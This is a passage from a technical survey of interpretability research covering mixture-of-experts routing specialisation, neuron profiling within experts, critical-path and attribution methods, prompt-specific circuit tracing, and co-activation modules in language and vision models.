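*OpenMoE* (2024) examined a third model and found little specialisation by programming language, but a relatively clear pattern for natural languages and mathematical text. The strongest pattern was that the router sent particular tokens to the same few experts regardless of context, which the paper calls context-independent specialisation.

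An expert that activates mainly on certain tokens can appear to specialize in a domain, because domains use different words. In OLMoE's layer 7, expert 3 handles many family words, such as "daughter", "husband" and "brother", and it is also one of the three most active experts on books. A record sorted by domain would make it look like a book expert, although it may only respond to words that are more common in books than in code. The same confounding made a football neuron look like a French neuron. The current token does not fully explain routing, which in OLMoE's later layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict.

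A finding that experts do not specialise by topic when processing text may not hold for images. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of grouping activations in two models that process both. Text activations grouped better by part of speech than by dataset, while image activations grouped better by dataset than by colour or position in the picture. Many experts were also selected mostly for one kind of input. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, text accounted for at most 5 per cent of the selections of each of 462 experts, in a sample with equal numbers of text tokens and image patches.

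A routing record also shows only what an expert receives. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) distinguishes an expert's input from its functional specialisation, which it measures by the words that the expert's output makes more likely. Some experts in OLMoE may receive tokens from any subject but consistently promote the same words, so they would look unspecialised in a routing record despite performing a narrow task. Functional specialisation in OLMoE rises sharply in the late layers.

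An expert can process nearly all the tokens from one domain even when most of the tokens it processes come from other domains. Suppose arXiv makes up 2 per cent of all tokens, and an expert processes every arXiv token and 12.5 per cent of all tokens. ArXiv then accounts for only 2 / 12.5, or 16 per cent, of the tokens the expert processes. The label "the arXiv expert" would correctly describe where arXiv tokens go but leave out the other 84 per cent of the expert's input.

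### Superposed specialisation

Lasy and colleagues, in a preprint from October 2026, propose that experts do specialise, but in collections of unrelated things. Text contains far more narrow topics and constructions, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert must receive several. They compare two hypotheses:

- **Domain specialisation:** an expert's micro-domains are similar, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures.
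- **Superposed specialisation:** they are mostly unrelated, much like the meanings of a polysemantic neuron.

They give two reasons to expect the second. Unrelated micro-domains rarely occur together, so an expert can handle them without much interference. Load balancing may also contribute, because if a training batch contains few subjects, the router has to spread each one over many experts to keep their loads even. This argument requires fairly small batches. OLMoE's batches contain about four million tokens, enough for a wide mix of subjects, so the argument would apply to OLMoE only if training enforced the balance within smaller groups of text.

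To test the hypotheses, the researchers looked for the SAE features that best predict when the router selects each expert. They used the routing margin, m_i = h_i − τ_i, where τ_i is the k-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects expert i when its margin is positive. For a feature with activation z and direction d, they estimated its contribution to the margin as

c = z · (d · ∇m_i),

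where ∇m_i is the gradient, which gives the change in the margin for a small change in each number of x. Features ranked highly if their positive contributions were larger on tokens that went to the expert than on other tokens.

They took the 20 highest-ranked features for each expert, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They then counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. Under the strictest form of domain specialisation, the count would be 1, and under complete superposition it would be close to 20. Random assignment to 50 equal clusters would give an average of 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

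These numbers rule out one narrow topic per expert, but they are weaker evidence against broad domains. With 50 clusters, a medical expert's features could reasonably fall into several, so a prediction of exactly 1 is easy to refute. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts retain some thematic coherence because the counts are below the 16.6 expected by chance, but that figure would be lower if the clusters were unequal in size. The published counts also cover only one layer in each model.

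In a second test, researchers repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile. For each expert, they divided each subset's share of the expert's tokens by that subset's share of all tokens. This equals the measure used for OLMoE divided by the expert's overall load. A few experts had high ratios for subsets such as GitHub or arXiv, but most ratios were close to or below 1. If each subset had its own experts, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be very high. The results are evidence against experts that specialize in individual subsets, though experts could still specialize in domains that span several subsets.

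### Predicting an expert's use from a description

A large number of clusters could also mean that routing has no meaningful pattern. Lasy and colleagues therefore tested whether a written description could predict when an expert was active. Their method, RouterInterp, takes an expert's top 45 features and collects passages where each feature is active, some with the expert active and some without. A language model turns these into one description. Another model then uses the description to judge whether new passages contain tokens routed to the expert, which 15 do and 85 do not.

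The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the passages the judge picks that involve the expert, and recall is the share of the expert's passages that the judge picks. Picking every passage would give a precision of 0.15, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.26. The table shows the average scores on gpt-oss-20b.

| Basis for the prediction | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
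| Always predict "active" | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 |
| Language model's summary of frequent tokens | 0.35 |
| Method from *The Expert Strikes Back* | 0.38 |
| Language model's summary of frequent token pairs | 0.42 |
| Language model's summary of whole passages | 0.42 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 |

RouterInterp scored 0.49 and the token list 0.30, but part of that gain comes from using a language model to write the description. The gain over the best descriptions written without SAE features is about 0.07. On OLMoE, RouterInterp scored 0.60 and the token list 0.34. The descriptions are informative but far from complete, since on gpt-oss-20b just over half of the passages they picked out did not involve the expert. They often list unrelated subjects. For example, one expert responded to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and also to herbs and spices.

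*The Expert Strikes Back* reports F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, but its test used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always predicting "active" would score 0.67. It also took its positive examples from those that activated the expert most strongly, and it accepted looser matches. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable.

In a separate experiment, Lasy and colleagues measured how much routing depends on the token itself by training simple classifiers to predict the router's selections for about a million tokens. In layer 11 of OLMoE, token frequencies alone gave an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.74 for classifiers that used SAE features. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73, and across five of that model's layers, the score from token frequencies ranged from 0.30 to 0.47. Token identity therefore explains much of OLMoE's routing but considerably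 less of gpt-oss-20b's, so the 2024 finding that routing follows tokens may not apply equally to newer models.

RouterInterp also depends on the quality of the SAE. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the SAE reconstructed activations worst, classifiers that used individual residual-stream values beat those that used SAE features.

### Neurons inside experts

An expert contains hundreds of neurons, and different inputs may use different ones. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, a preprint dated November 2026, measure this with routing-aware magnitude profiling (RAMP). For a neuron i in expert e, the score on a set of texts is

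I = ‖w_i‖ · √( Σ_t [g_e(t) · a_i(t) · u_i(t)]² ).

Here t runs over the tokens. As before, a·u is the neuron's gated output and w_i is its vector of output weights. The expert's routing weight, g_e, is zero when the router does not select the expert. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared sizes of the neuron's contributions over all tokens. For example, if w_i has length 1, the gated output is 4 on each of three tokens, and the routing weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, then the contributions have sizes 2, 1 and 0. The score is √5, or about 2.24.

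The researchers studied six models with nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group for open-ended generation and one for multiple-choice questions, while code had only a generation group. They split each group's 128 documents into halves. For each half, they selected the 6.25 per cent of neurons with the highest scores in every layer, then measured the share of neurons that pairs of these sets had in common. Random sets would share about 6.25 per cent.

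| Model | Overlap, same group | Overlap, different groups | Different groups, if only routing varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 30% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 32% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 58% | 15% | 49% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 74% | 24% | 40% |

Two halves of the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons, and different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent. But routing could produce some of this difference on its own. If the router sends most medical text to a few experts, neurons in those experts will score highly on both halves of the medical group, even if the neurons within each expert are interchangeable.

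Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated, as a baseline, the overlap expected if the same number of neurons in each expert were chosen at random. If an expert has N neurons, of which c are in the first set and c′ in the second, the expected number in common is c·c′/N. With 768 neurons and 384 in each set, for example, 192 would match by chance. The actual overlap was 66 per cent for Qwen3, compared with a baseline of 38 per cent, and 58 per cent for Qwen1.5, compared with 18 per cent. Across the six models, the actual overlap exceeded the baseline by 22 to 40 percentage points.

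This shows that the same neurons within an expert recur, but they could recur because they are large on every kind of text. The last column of the table gives the overlap we would expect if each expert's neurons kept the same ranking on every group and only the number selected from each expert changed. The real overlap between groups was much lower, so the ranking within an expert depends on the input. The difference remained when the researchers divided each score by the square root of the number of tokens sent to the expert, which removes the effect of how often the router used that expert.

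Vocabulary could also have explained the gap. Repeating the analysis with only the tokens that appeared in both halves of all nine groups left 74 to 91 per cent of the gap, so the same tokens involved different neurons in different contexts. However, this check used only 6 to 11 distinct tokens per model, which cover 9 to 16 per cent of the text.

Task format had a large effect on which neurons were selected. Averaged over four selection rates, generation and multiple-choice texts on the same subject shared only 35 per cent of their selected neurons, compared with 67 per cent for two halves of the multiple-choice group and 61 per cent for two halves of the generation group. A set of "medical" neurons chosen only from multiple-choice questions would therefore include many neurons that respond to the format. The gap between subjects was still at least 40 percentage points among texts in a single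 format, so format does not account for the main result.

The source of the text remains a possible confound. Both halves of each group came from the same datasets, so some of their shared neurons may respond to how those datasets phrase or lay out text. All the code, for example, came from two closely related collections. A stronger test would compare neurons selected on one medical dataset with neurons selected on an unrelated medical dataset.

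An ablation experiment partly addresses this concern. When the researchers zeroed the top 10 per cent of neurons for code, scores on two programming tests from other sources fell to 0.4 per cent or less in all six models. Removing a random 10 per cent lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points on any task. However, they tested each ablated model only on tasks that matched the removed neurons. Without scores on other subjects, it is unclear whether the code neurons matter mainly for code or for everything the model does.

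### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two preprints largely agree about whole experts. Lasy and colleagues find that an expert receives many unrelated kinds of input, and Zhou and colleagues find that experts serve several domains. Zhou and colleagues also find that different inputs rely on different neurons inside the expert. An expert that handles both preprocessor directives and spices could use a different group of neurons for each.

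The studies differ more on how strongly experts prefer domains. Zhou and colleagues identified experts with an unusually large share of the neurons selected for only one text group. In all six models, the router preferred those experts for new text from that group, though only slightly in Qwen1.5. In OLMoE, these experts made up 17 per cent of the total but received 30 per cent of the router's selections on their own group, compared with 17 per cent on the others. This moderate preference is compatible with the nearly proportional routing that Lasy and colleagues found, especially as they measured it in a different model and on broader categories of text.

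*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs (2026)* attributes routing to the geometry of the model's internal vectors, not necessarily to domain expertise. This explanation is also compatible with the neuron results, because an expert's neurons can respond differently to inputs that the router groups together for other reasons.

The router's choice of experts settles earlier in training than the importance rankings of neurons, which supports treating experts and neurons as separate levels. Muennighoff and colleagues found that after only 1 per cent of OLMoE's pre-training, up to about 60 per cent of the router's selections matched those of the final model. When Zhou and colleagues ranked OLMoE's neurons by importance, the rankings at the first and last pre-training checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34. Some neuron rankings changed substantially between neighbouring checkpoints even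 when at most 5 per cent of the routing load moved between experts. An expert can therefore keep receiving much the same tokens while the neurons that process them change.

Components at either level may have more than one meaning. Between 60 and 72 per cent of the neurons selected for one text group were also selected for at least one other, and a neuron selected only for medicine could still respond to several unrelated medical topics. Why the router groups unrelated inputs is also unclear. Lasy and colleagues suggest that these inputs may need similar processing, but did not test this. Calculating RAMP scores separately for two unrelated kinds of text sent to the same expert could test it. A large overlap between the selected neurons would suggest that the expert performs the same computation on both, while little overlap would suggest two different computations.

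## Tracing the components that one input uses

Activation probabilities and RAMP scores both combine data from many tokens, which hides how activity varies between inputs. For example, if a neuron responds to football, its average activity understates its response to match reports and overstates its response to other articles. Researchers can avoid this problem by tracing one input at a time, looking for the components that produced each output before combining the results.

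### The active sub-network

In a ReLU network, a neuron whose inputs have the weighted sum q outputs ReLU(q) = q·G, where the gate G is 1 when q is positive and 0 otherwise. The gates change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. For a given input, the neurons whose gates are 1 and the weights between them form the active sub-network, and all other neurons output 0.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, write the output as a sum over paths. A path p starts at one input number, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Leaving out bias terms,

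y(x) = Σ_p x_p · A(x, p) · v(p),

where x_p is the input number at the start of the path and v(p) is the product of the weights along it. A(x, p) is the product of the gates, so it is 1 if every neuron on the path is on and 0 if any is off.

The network with four hidden units has two inputs and therefore eight paths. On P = (1, 0), the units h1, h3 and h4 are on. The paths from x1 through them have values of 1, 2 and 0, which add up to the output, 3. The same three units are on whenever x1 is positive, x2 is negative and x1 + x2 is positive, and the output there is 3·x1 + 2·x2. A ReLU network is linear in this way around any input where no neuron is exactly at its threshold.

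Researchers can compare two inputs by counting the paths that are active on both. P and Q share only the two paths through h3. Listing every path is impractical in a larger network, since ten input neurons and three hidden layers of 100 neurons already give ten million paths. Researchers usually record which units are active instead.

The on-off pattern holds a lot of information. Lakshminarayanan and Singh took the gates from one network, held them fixed, and trained new weights with them. On small image-classification tasks, the new weights generalised as well as an ordinary ReLU network when the gates came from late in the first network's training, and less well when they came from early in it. This supports recording which units are on, although some active units, such as h4, have no effect on the output.

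### Critical data routing paths

*Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to find a much smaller set of units for each image. The paper mainly studied VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection.

1. Attach a gate λᵢ to every channel, and multiply the channel's map by it. All gates start at 1, which leaves the network unchanged.
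2. Keep the network's weights fixed, and adjust the gates for 30 steps to minimise L(f(x), f(x; λ)) + γ·Σ|λᵢ|, with every λᵢ at least 0.
3. Among the settings that leave the top prediction unchanged, choose the one with the lowest total. If there are none, set all the gates back to 1.
4. Take the channels whose gates are above zero as the critical data routing path.

The first term, L, is the cross-entropy between the original network's class probabilities and those of the gated network. It doesn't use the correct label, so the method also finds a path when the prediction is wrong. The second term is an L1 penalty, which pushes every gate down with the same force. With γ at 0.05, a gate keeps shrinking as long as lowering it by a small amount ε raises L by less than 0.05·ε. Gates can also rise above 1, so the remaining channels can compensate for those that are removed.

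The paths contained 13.5 per cent of the channels on average. The gated network's top five guesses included the correct class for 88.5 per cent of images, compared with 90.0 per cent for the full network. A simpler method, which removed the channels with the smallest activations until the prediction changed, kept 88.8 per cent of the channels. This comparison somewhat favours the gates, because the simpler method could not amplify the remaining channels and stopped as soon as the prediction changed.

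Wang and colleagues also tested the paths by ablation. Removing the 1 per cent of each path's channels with the largest gates, about five channels per image, cut the network's accuracy by 34 per cent. Removing the whole path reduced it to nearly zero. The channels with the largest gates clearly matter, but a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen active channels would show how much more they matter than others.

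To compare images, the researchers joined all of an image's gates into one list of about 4,000 numbers. Clusters of these lists matched the ImageNet classes more closely in later layers than in early ones. The researchers also found groups within a class. Photographs of tench, a fish, split into three groups: side views, anglers holding their catch, and awkward pictures, including one that had been rotated. Averaging all tench images would have merged these groups.

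When the researchers altered an image slightly to make the network misclassify it, its path in later layers also moved away from the original image's path and towards those of the false class. For similar classes, such as tabby cat and tiger cat, the paths overlapped too much to show a clear change.

*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) applies the idea to whole classes and reports that the critical paths of different classes hardly overlap. A network reduced to one class's path, with 90 per cent fewer neurons in its higher layers, recognised 98.6 per cent of that class's images on average but wrongly accepted 11 per cent of other images.

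One early complaint about the gates was that they are slow, because they need separate training for every image. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) proposes a faster alternative based on profiling, the technique programmers use to find which parts of a program run most often. A more basic problem is that a set of channels can preserve the prediction without being the set that produced it.

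### Silent units that pruning switches on

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, object to any method that looks for the smallest set of units that gives the same output, because removing an active unit changes the inputs to the next layer. If the removed unit was keeping another unit below its threshold, the second unit can switch on and take over.

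A network with four units, a to d, is enough to show the effect. Its input is x = 1.

| | Rule | Full network | After removing b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 |
| b | ReLU(x) | 1 | 0 |
| c | ReLU(b) | 1 | 0 |
| d | ReLU(a − 2b) | 0 | 1 |
| Output y | c + d | 1 | 1 |

In the full network, the output comes entirely from b and c, while d is inactive. But a and d on their own also give an output of 1. Both pairs have two units and reproduce the output exactly, so a search for the smallest sufficient set could return either pair, even though the input used b and c.

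To test how large this effect could be in a real network, the researchers deliberately built a bad pruning method. At each step, it estimated how much each neuron affected the output, then removed the one with the smallest effect above zero. Silent neurons have an estimated effect of exactly zero, so the method never removed them while they were silent, and some became active as it removed their neighbours. On VGG-16, with 1,000 ImageNet images and 10 per cent of neurons kept, about 69 per cent of the neurons in the final paths had been silent in the full network.

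The corresponding figure for the 2018 gating method was about 8 per cent, but its paths drifted much further from the originally active neurons when the gates started at random values instead of 1. The figure of 69 per cent therefore reflects what the pruning objective allows, and 8 per cent is the fairer measure of the published method. Khakzar and colleagues accept that the method's paths still roughly contain the important neurons, which would explain why Wang and colleagues found sensible clusters. However, this depended on starting the gates at 1, a choice the 2018 paper did not discuss, and nothing in the objective prevents the drift.

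The researchers also restricted the network to one path and generated images that maximised its response. For a photograph of figs, the paths from pruning mostly produced noise, although the gates that started at 1 did better. Paths chosen by the researchers' own method produced recognisable figs with only 2 per cent of neurons.

### Ranking units by their contribution

That method ranks neurons by how much they contribute to the output in the unmodified network, and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The simplest contribution score multiplies a neuron's activation a by the gradient of the output:

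c = |a · ∂y/∂a|.

The product estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. Running the network once and calculating the gradients with one backward pass gives this estimate for every neuron. In the small network above, b and c score 1, while a and d score 0, so the method selects the right pair.

Exact ablation would have missed b, because d takes over when b is removed and the output stays at 1. The gradient gives the better answer here because it describes the network as it ran, with d switched off. However, the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

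The second score uses integrated gradients. It scales a layer's activations up from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each neuron's average by its activation. Khakzar and colleagues used 50 steps. They present the score as an approximation of the Shapley value, which is a neuron's average effect when it joins each possible subset of the other neurons in its layer. The two differ in the small network, where integrated gradients give a score of 0 to a and 1 to b. The exact Shapley value gives 0.5 to each because it includes the artificial case where a is present without b and switches d on.

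Both scores, and the exact Shapley value, are zero for a silent neuron, because replacing an activation of zero with zero changes nothing, whichever other neurons are present. This depends on treating zero as the absence of a signal. If d usually has an activation of 2, its silence on this input lowers the output by 2 compared with normal, and a score measured from the average would be −2. A zero baseline therefore leaves out any information carried by silence, such as the low activations that helped to identify English text.

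To check that a path reflected the image's content, the researchers held all neurons outside it at their actual values and calculated which pixels most affected the output through the path. Using the actual values instead of zero keeps inactive neurons inactive. They then removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network to see how much accuracy it lost. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy averaged over a range of removal levels was about 0.10 when they selected pixels using integrated gradients on neurons, and 0.24 when they used integrated gradients on the pixels themselves (lower is better). Grad-CAM, a standard method, also scored about 0.10. The selected pixels were clearly informative, but this is indirect evidence about the neurons.

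### Neurons in language models

A transformer has no exact active sub-network because its SiLU neurons rarely output exactly zero and its attention weights change with the input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called RelP to approximate the model as linear for one input. SiLU(q) equals q·σ(q), where σ(q) is a number between 0 and 1 that acts like the ReLU gate. RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged, but when it calculates gradients it treats σ(q), the attention weights and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream as constants. It also halves the gradient in each gated neuron, where two quantities are multiplied, so that their joint effect is not counted twice.

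A neuron's score is then its activation times the gradient of the chosen output. If the researcher has a contrasting input x′, the score becomes

(v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v,

where v is the neuron's activation and m is the output of interest. This version removes the assumption about silent units. A neuron with an activation of 0 on "The parent" and 3 on "The parents" has a difference of −3 on the first phrase, so it can receive a large score for being silent.

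The researchers tested the scores on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". They averaged each neuron's score over 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and set the rest to their mean activations. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb on new sentences, and removing them eliminated nearly all of that preference. RelP needs one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients that the researchers tested needs ten. RelP also usually found smaller circuits of the same quality.

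To trace circuits for single prompts rather than a whole task, the researchers used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For each question, they kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the total score of the model's five most likely next tokens. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons met this threshold. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. They then scaled each group's activations up or down. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, and scaling five of the six groups changed the top answer in the expected way.

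This is good evidence that the model identifies the state before naming its capital. However, the 23 hand-picked neurons are only 9 per cent of the trace, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. The threshold also excludes neurons with negative scores, which work against the answer. RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it does not explain why a head attended to one word instead of another.

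### Prompt families

ACC++ traces exactly that. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from the score that an attention head gives to a pair of tokens, before the softmax turns scores into attention weights:

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s.

Here x_d is the residual stream at the token the head is processing, x_s is the residual stream at a token it may attend to, and Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, and each pair acts as a separate communication channel. The method then works backwards through the model.

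1. Start with the heads that directly favour the correct answer, and find the tokens they attend to.
2. For each such head, split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components, and split each output along the directions of Ω. Every combination of one component and one direction is a possible signal.
3. Rank the signals by how much they raise the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
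4. Remove the signals in order until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for the earlier heads that sent those signals.

All of this uses activations from a single forward run, with no second prompt and no patching. On one task in GPT-2 Small, an earlier version of the method found an average of 205 components per prompt, and ACC++ finds 85. The removal test in step 4 shows that the head's attention depends on the signals, but doesn't show whether the answer does. Franco and colleagues also ablated some of the signals during full runs and often found a measurable effect on the task. The method can identify an MLP block as the source of a signal but does not trace what caused the block to produce it, which is the opposite of RelP's gap.

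The task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should answer "Mary". The researchers used 15 wordings and put the correct name first in some prompts and second in others. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, then compared each pair of circuits by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of the pair's distinct signals that appear in both circuits. For example, two circuits with 150 signals each, 100 of them shared, have 200 distinct signals in total and a distance of 0.5.

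The circuits fell into clear families. GPT-2 Small had two, one for each order of the names, and the wording made little difference. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, had a larger number of small families, grouped by wording.

The two GPT-2 families share many components, including a late head that copies the correct name to the output, but this head receives different information in each. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the name comes first, that description cannot apply, and the copying head depends on more general signals about repeated structure. A record of active heads would include the copying head in both cases but would not show this difference in its inputs. The descriptions are less certain, since only 63 per cent of GPT-2's signals, and 31 per cent of those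 in the larger Gemma-2 2B, passed a statistical test of whether their descriptions fitted.

A multilingual model showed a similar pattern on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Circuits for different languages largely shared components but often used different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though this comparison covers only six pairs of languages.

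### From single inputs to a circuit for a type

To find one circuit for a whole input type, a researcher has to combine the paths of many inputs. The researcher can start by computing each component's frequency, the share of inputs whose path includes it. This resembles an activation probability, but it measures how often a component contributes to the output rather than how often it is active. The circuit can then include every component with a frequency above zero (the union of the paths), only those with a frequency of 1 (the intersection), or those that meet a threshold in between, such as 50 per cent.

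Suppose a researcher traces ten prompts. Six use component A followed by C, and four use B followed by C. C needs input from either A or B to work. One trace also includes component D by mistake.

| Rule | Resulting circuit | Prompts it can handle | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | A, B, C, D | 10 | which components belong together, and which are errors |
| Intersection | C | 0 | both routes to C |
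| Frequency of at least 50% | A, C | 6 | the less common route |
| One circuit per family | A, C and B, C | 10 | differences within each family |

Errors in the traces make both the union and the intersection of the paths less reliable as the sample grows. If each trace has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly including a given component, that component has a 63 per cent chance of appearing in the union of 100 paths. If each trace has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a component that all 100 inputs used, that component has only a 0.6 per cent chance of appearing in the intersection. A frequency threshold is much less sensitive to occasional errors, but it discards routes that few inputs use along with the errors.

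Even when the tracing is accurate, keeping only the components that every input uses can discard a substantial part of the mechanism. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that explain a task with prompts that give examples of it. On average, the two styles shared 73 per cent of the attention heads that the paper links to a given task, so keeping only the shared heads would drop about a quarter of them.

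Arora and colleagues averaged contribution scores for subject-verb agreement, which avoids having to decide whether each path includes a given component. But positive and negative scores can cancel out. A neuron that adds 2 to the correct answer's score on half the inputs and subtracts 2 on the other half averages zero, the same as a neuron that does nothing. A neuron that has a large effect on only 5 per cent of inputs also gets a low average.

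Franco and colleagues keep the families separate and represent each one by the traced circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its family. The model used this circuit on a real prompt, unlike a union or an average. The number of families still depends on how different two circuits must be before the researcher separates them.

A component that appears in every path for one type may also appear in every path for other types. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore splits each pair of task circuits into a shared core and the parts specific to each task. With RelP scores, the shared core was 11 to 31 per cent of the two circuits' combined components, and most of it was MLP blocks. Other scoring methods gave a larger core, so which components appear specific to a task depends partly on how the researcher measures contribution.

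## Grouping components that activate together

Tracing methods such as ACC++ find connections as well as components, because they work backwards from each component to those that fed it. A record of activations contains only components and their values. To turn it into a proposed circuit, researchers link components that tend to be active on the same inputs and treat each cluster as a module, a group of components that may work together. This grouping needs little computation beyond the recording, and it can reveal groups that nobody thought to look for. However, it assumes that components active together are connected, or at least do something together.

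### Measuring co-activation

One common measure is the Pearson correlation, r, which uses the size of the activations. It is 1 if two components' activations rise and fall exactly in step, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Another is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which only uses whether each component is active:

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ].

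P(i) and P(j) are the shares of tokens on which each component is active, and P(i, j) is the share on which both are active. If the components were independent, P(i, j) would equal P(i) · P(j) and the PMI would be 0. Each additional point of PMI means they are active together twice as often.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 tokens, component A is active on 100, B on 50, and both on 40. If A and B were independent, both would be active on about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 tokens. They are active together eight times as often, so their PMI is log₂ 8 = 3. The table compares this pair with others, using 1 for active and 0 for inactive to calculate the correlation.

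| A active | B active | Both active | Expected if independent | PMI | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 5 | −∞ | −0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 900 | 900 | 810 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

PMI gives much higher scores to pairs of rare components. In a record of 1,000 tokens, two components that are active only on the same single token score 10, although this could easily be a coincidence. Two components that are active on most of the tokens, and always on the same ones, score only 0.15 because they would often overlap anyway. Correlation gives both pairs the maximum score, so the choice of measure can greatly change the graph built from the same record.

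The researcher then links every pair that scores above a threshold. A layer with 4,608 SAE features has 10.6 million pairs, so this step produces many more false candidates by chance than screening neurons one at a time does.

The simplest way to find modules is to group all components connected by any chain of links. This can join components that have little in common. If the threshold is a correlation of 0.9, two components that are both linked to a third may have a correlation as low as 0.62, and two components four links apart may even be negatively correlated. Community detection algorithms, such as Leiden, find groups with more links among their members than chance would produce. They have a setting that controls how finely they divide the graph, and they can return groups even when the links are random. Shuffling each component's record and repeating the analysis would show how much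 structure to expect by chance.

### Modules of features in Gemma

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Google's Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. They built a separate graph for each prompt.

1. Run the prompt, and record every SAE feature's activation on every token.
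2. In each layer, keep the features that are among the five most active on at least one token.
3. Link two features in adjacent layers if their correlation across the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
4. Remove features that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large text collection, because these tend to respond in many unrelated contexts.
5. Remove features that have no links left, and treat each connected group as a module.

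A typical prompt stated the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then ended with "The capital city of China is". It had only about 30 tokens, and "China" appeared once. Two features active only on that token have a correlation of exactly 1, however strongly each responds. Step 3 therefore links any such pair in adjacent layers, whether or not one feature affects the other.

Most modules had little effect on the model's predictions when ablated, but for each prompt, two or three typically had a much larger effect. From these, the researchers chose modules to represent concepts, such as China, and relations, such as "capital city". Existing descriptions of the features were not reliable enough to guide this choice, since no feature in the modules for Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. For countries, the researchers ablated modules and chose those that changed the output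 in the expected way. For the other tasks, they combined several modules.

Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. With the China module ablated, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, all capitals. With the capital-city module ablated, no answer had a probability above 12 per cent, and the top five included "China" and "Shanghai".

The researchers then ablated one module and amplified another. For example, they ablated the China module and amplified the Nigeria module to see whether the model would answer "Abuja" when asked for China's capital. The prompts were worded differently from those used to find the modules. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the amplified modules.

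| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for country facts were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B. For verbs, changing the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that such general relations may depend more on attention heads.

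These success rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used results from the same tests to choose how much to amplify the modules. The best setting for changing the country was 10 per cent of each feature's highest recorded activation. The success rate was 87 per cent at a setting of 5 per cent, and 22 per cent at a setting of 25 per cent.

Using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation lowered the three country scores to 83, 83 and 75 per cent. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model spreads concepts over groups of features. That is plausible, but intervening on a module also changes more features at once. Comparing modules with the same number of features chosen for their individual effects would show whether co-activation is a good way to choose features.

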